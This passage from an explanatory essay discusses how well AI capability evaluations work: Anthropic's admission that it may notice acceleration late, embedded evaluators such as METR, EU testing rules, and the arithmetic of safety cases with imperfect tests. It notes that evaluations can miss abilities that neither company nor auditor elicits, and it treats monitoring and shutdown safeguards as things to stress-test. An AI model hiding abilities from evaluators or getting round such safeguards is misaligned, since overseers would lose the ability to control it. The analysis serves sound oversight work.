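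UA.News reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that development could accelerate faster than the company can build and test safety measures. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not in future. A commitment that takes effect at a threshold is of limited use if the company notices months later that it has crossed it.

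### Evaluators inside the company

One way to notice sooner is to use embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and see its models and data as they develop. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the company committed to having such evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it will do this on its own, while its other proposals for slowing down depend on the rest of the industry.

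McCandlish says METR's assessment began well before this commitment and is separate from it, but calls it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. The assessment also suggests that evaluation takes little labour, since it occupied two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Even at several times that effort, an evaluator who shortened the delay in recognising a crossing by a month would probably be worth it.

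Access alone doesn't make evaluators independent. If the company chooses them, decides what they see and can redact what they write, they may see a great deal and still be unable to warn anyone convincingly. METR's terms were better in one important respect, because it could say that the redactions mattered. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for such work, which removes another source of pressure. But Anthropic invited METR, and a company that expected bad news could choose not to invite evaluators.

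A legal duty would remove that choice. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, but developers can do the testing themselves. Signatories to the code of practice are also asked to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone suitable. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

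Even a strict audit requirement would be limited by what auditors can measure. An auditor can verify that a company ran the tests it promised, gave the agents a reasonable budget and reported all the results. These checks would prevent some of the worst practices, such as publishing only the flattering scores, but they wouldn't show whether the model has an ability that neither the company nor the auditor managed to elicit.

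### What an imperfect test can support

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barnett and Thiergart's objection, that evaluators can't tell whether they have found a model's best performance, is a reason not to rest such a case on evaluations alone. Evaluations can still be worth running. In the example with the $900 million miss, a test that overlooked one dangerous model in five cut the expected cost of mistakes from $80 million to $44 million.

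The same test isn't enough to justify release if the stakes are higher. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1%, but a clean result still leaves a 5% chance of danger. To get below 1% from the same starting point, the test would have to detect more than 96% of dangerous models. Nobody can show that a test is that good, because there is no collection of models known to be dangerous to try it on. Repeating the test doesn't help much, since the second run is likely to miss whatever the first one missed.

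People who worry about catastrophes and people who worry about ordinary misuse can therefore both be right about the same evaluation. The first group would need something besides the test, most obviously a safeguard that limits the damage, such as restricted access or monitoring that can shut the system down quickly. If safeguards made a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times, the cutoff would be 10% again, and a clean result from the imperfect test would be good enough. The company would then have to test the safeguards as carefully as the model, ideally by having people try to get around them.
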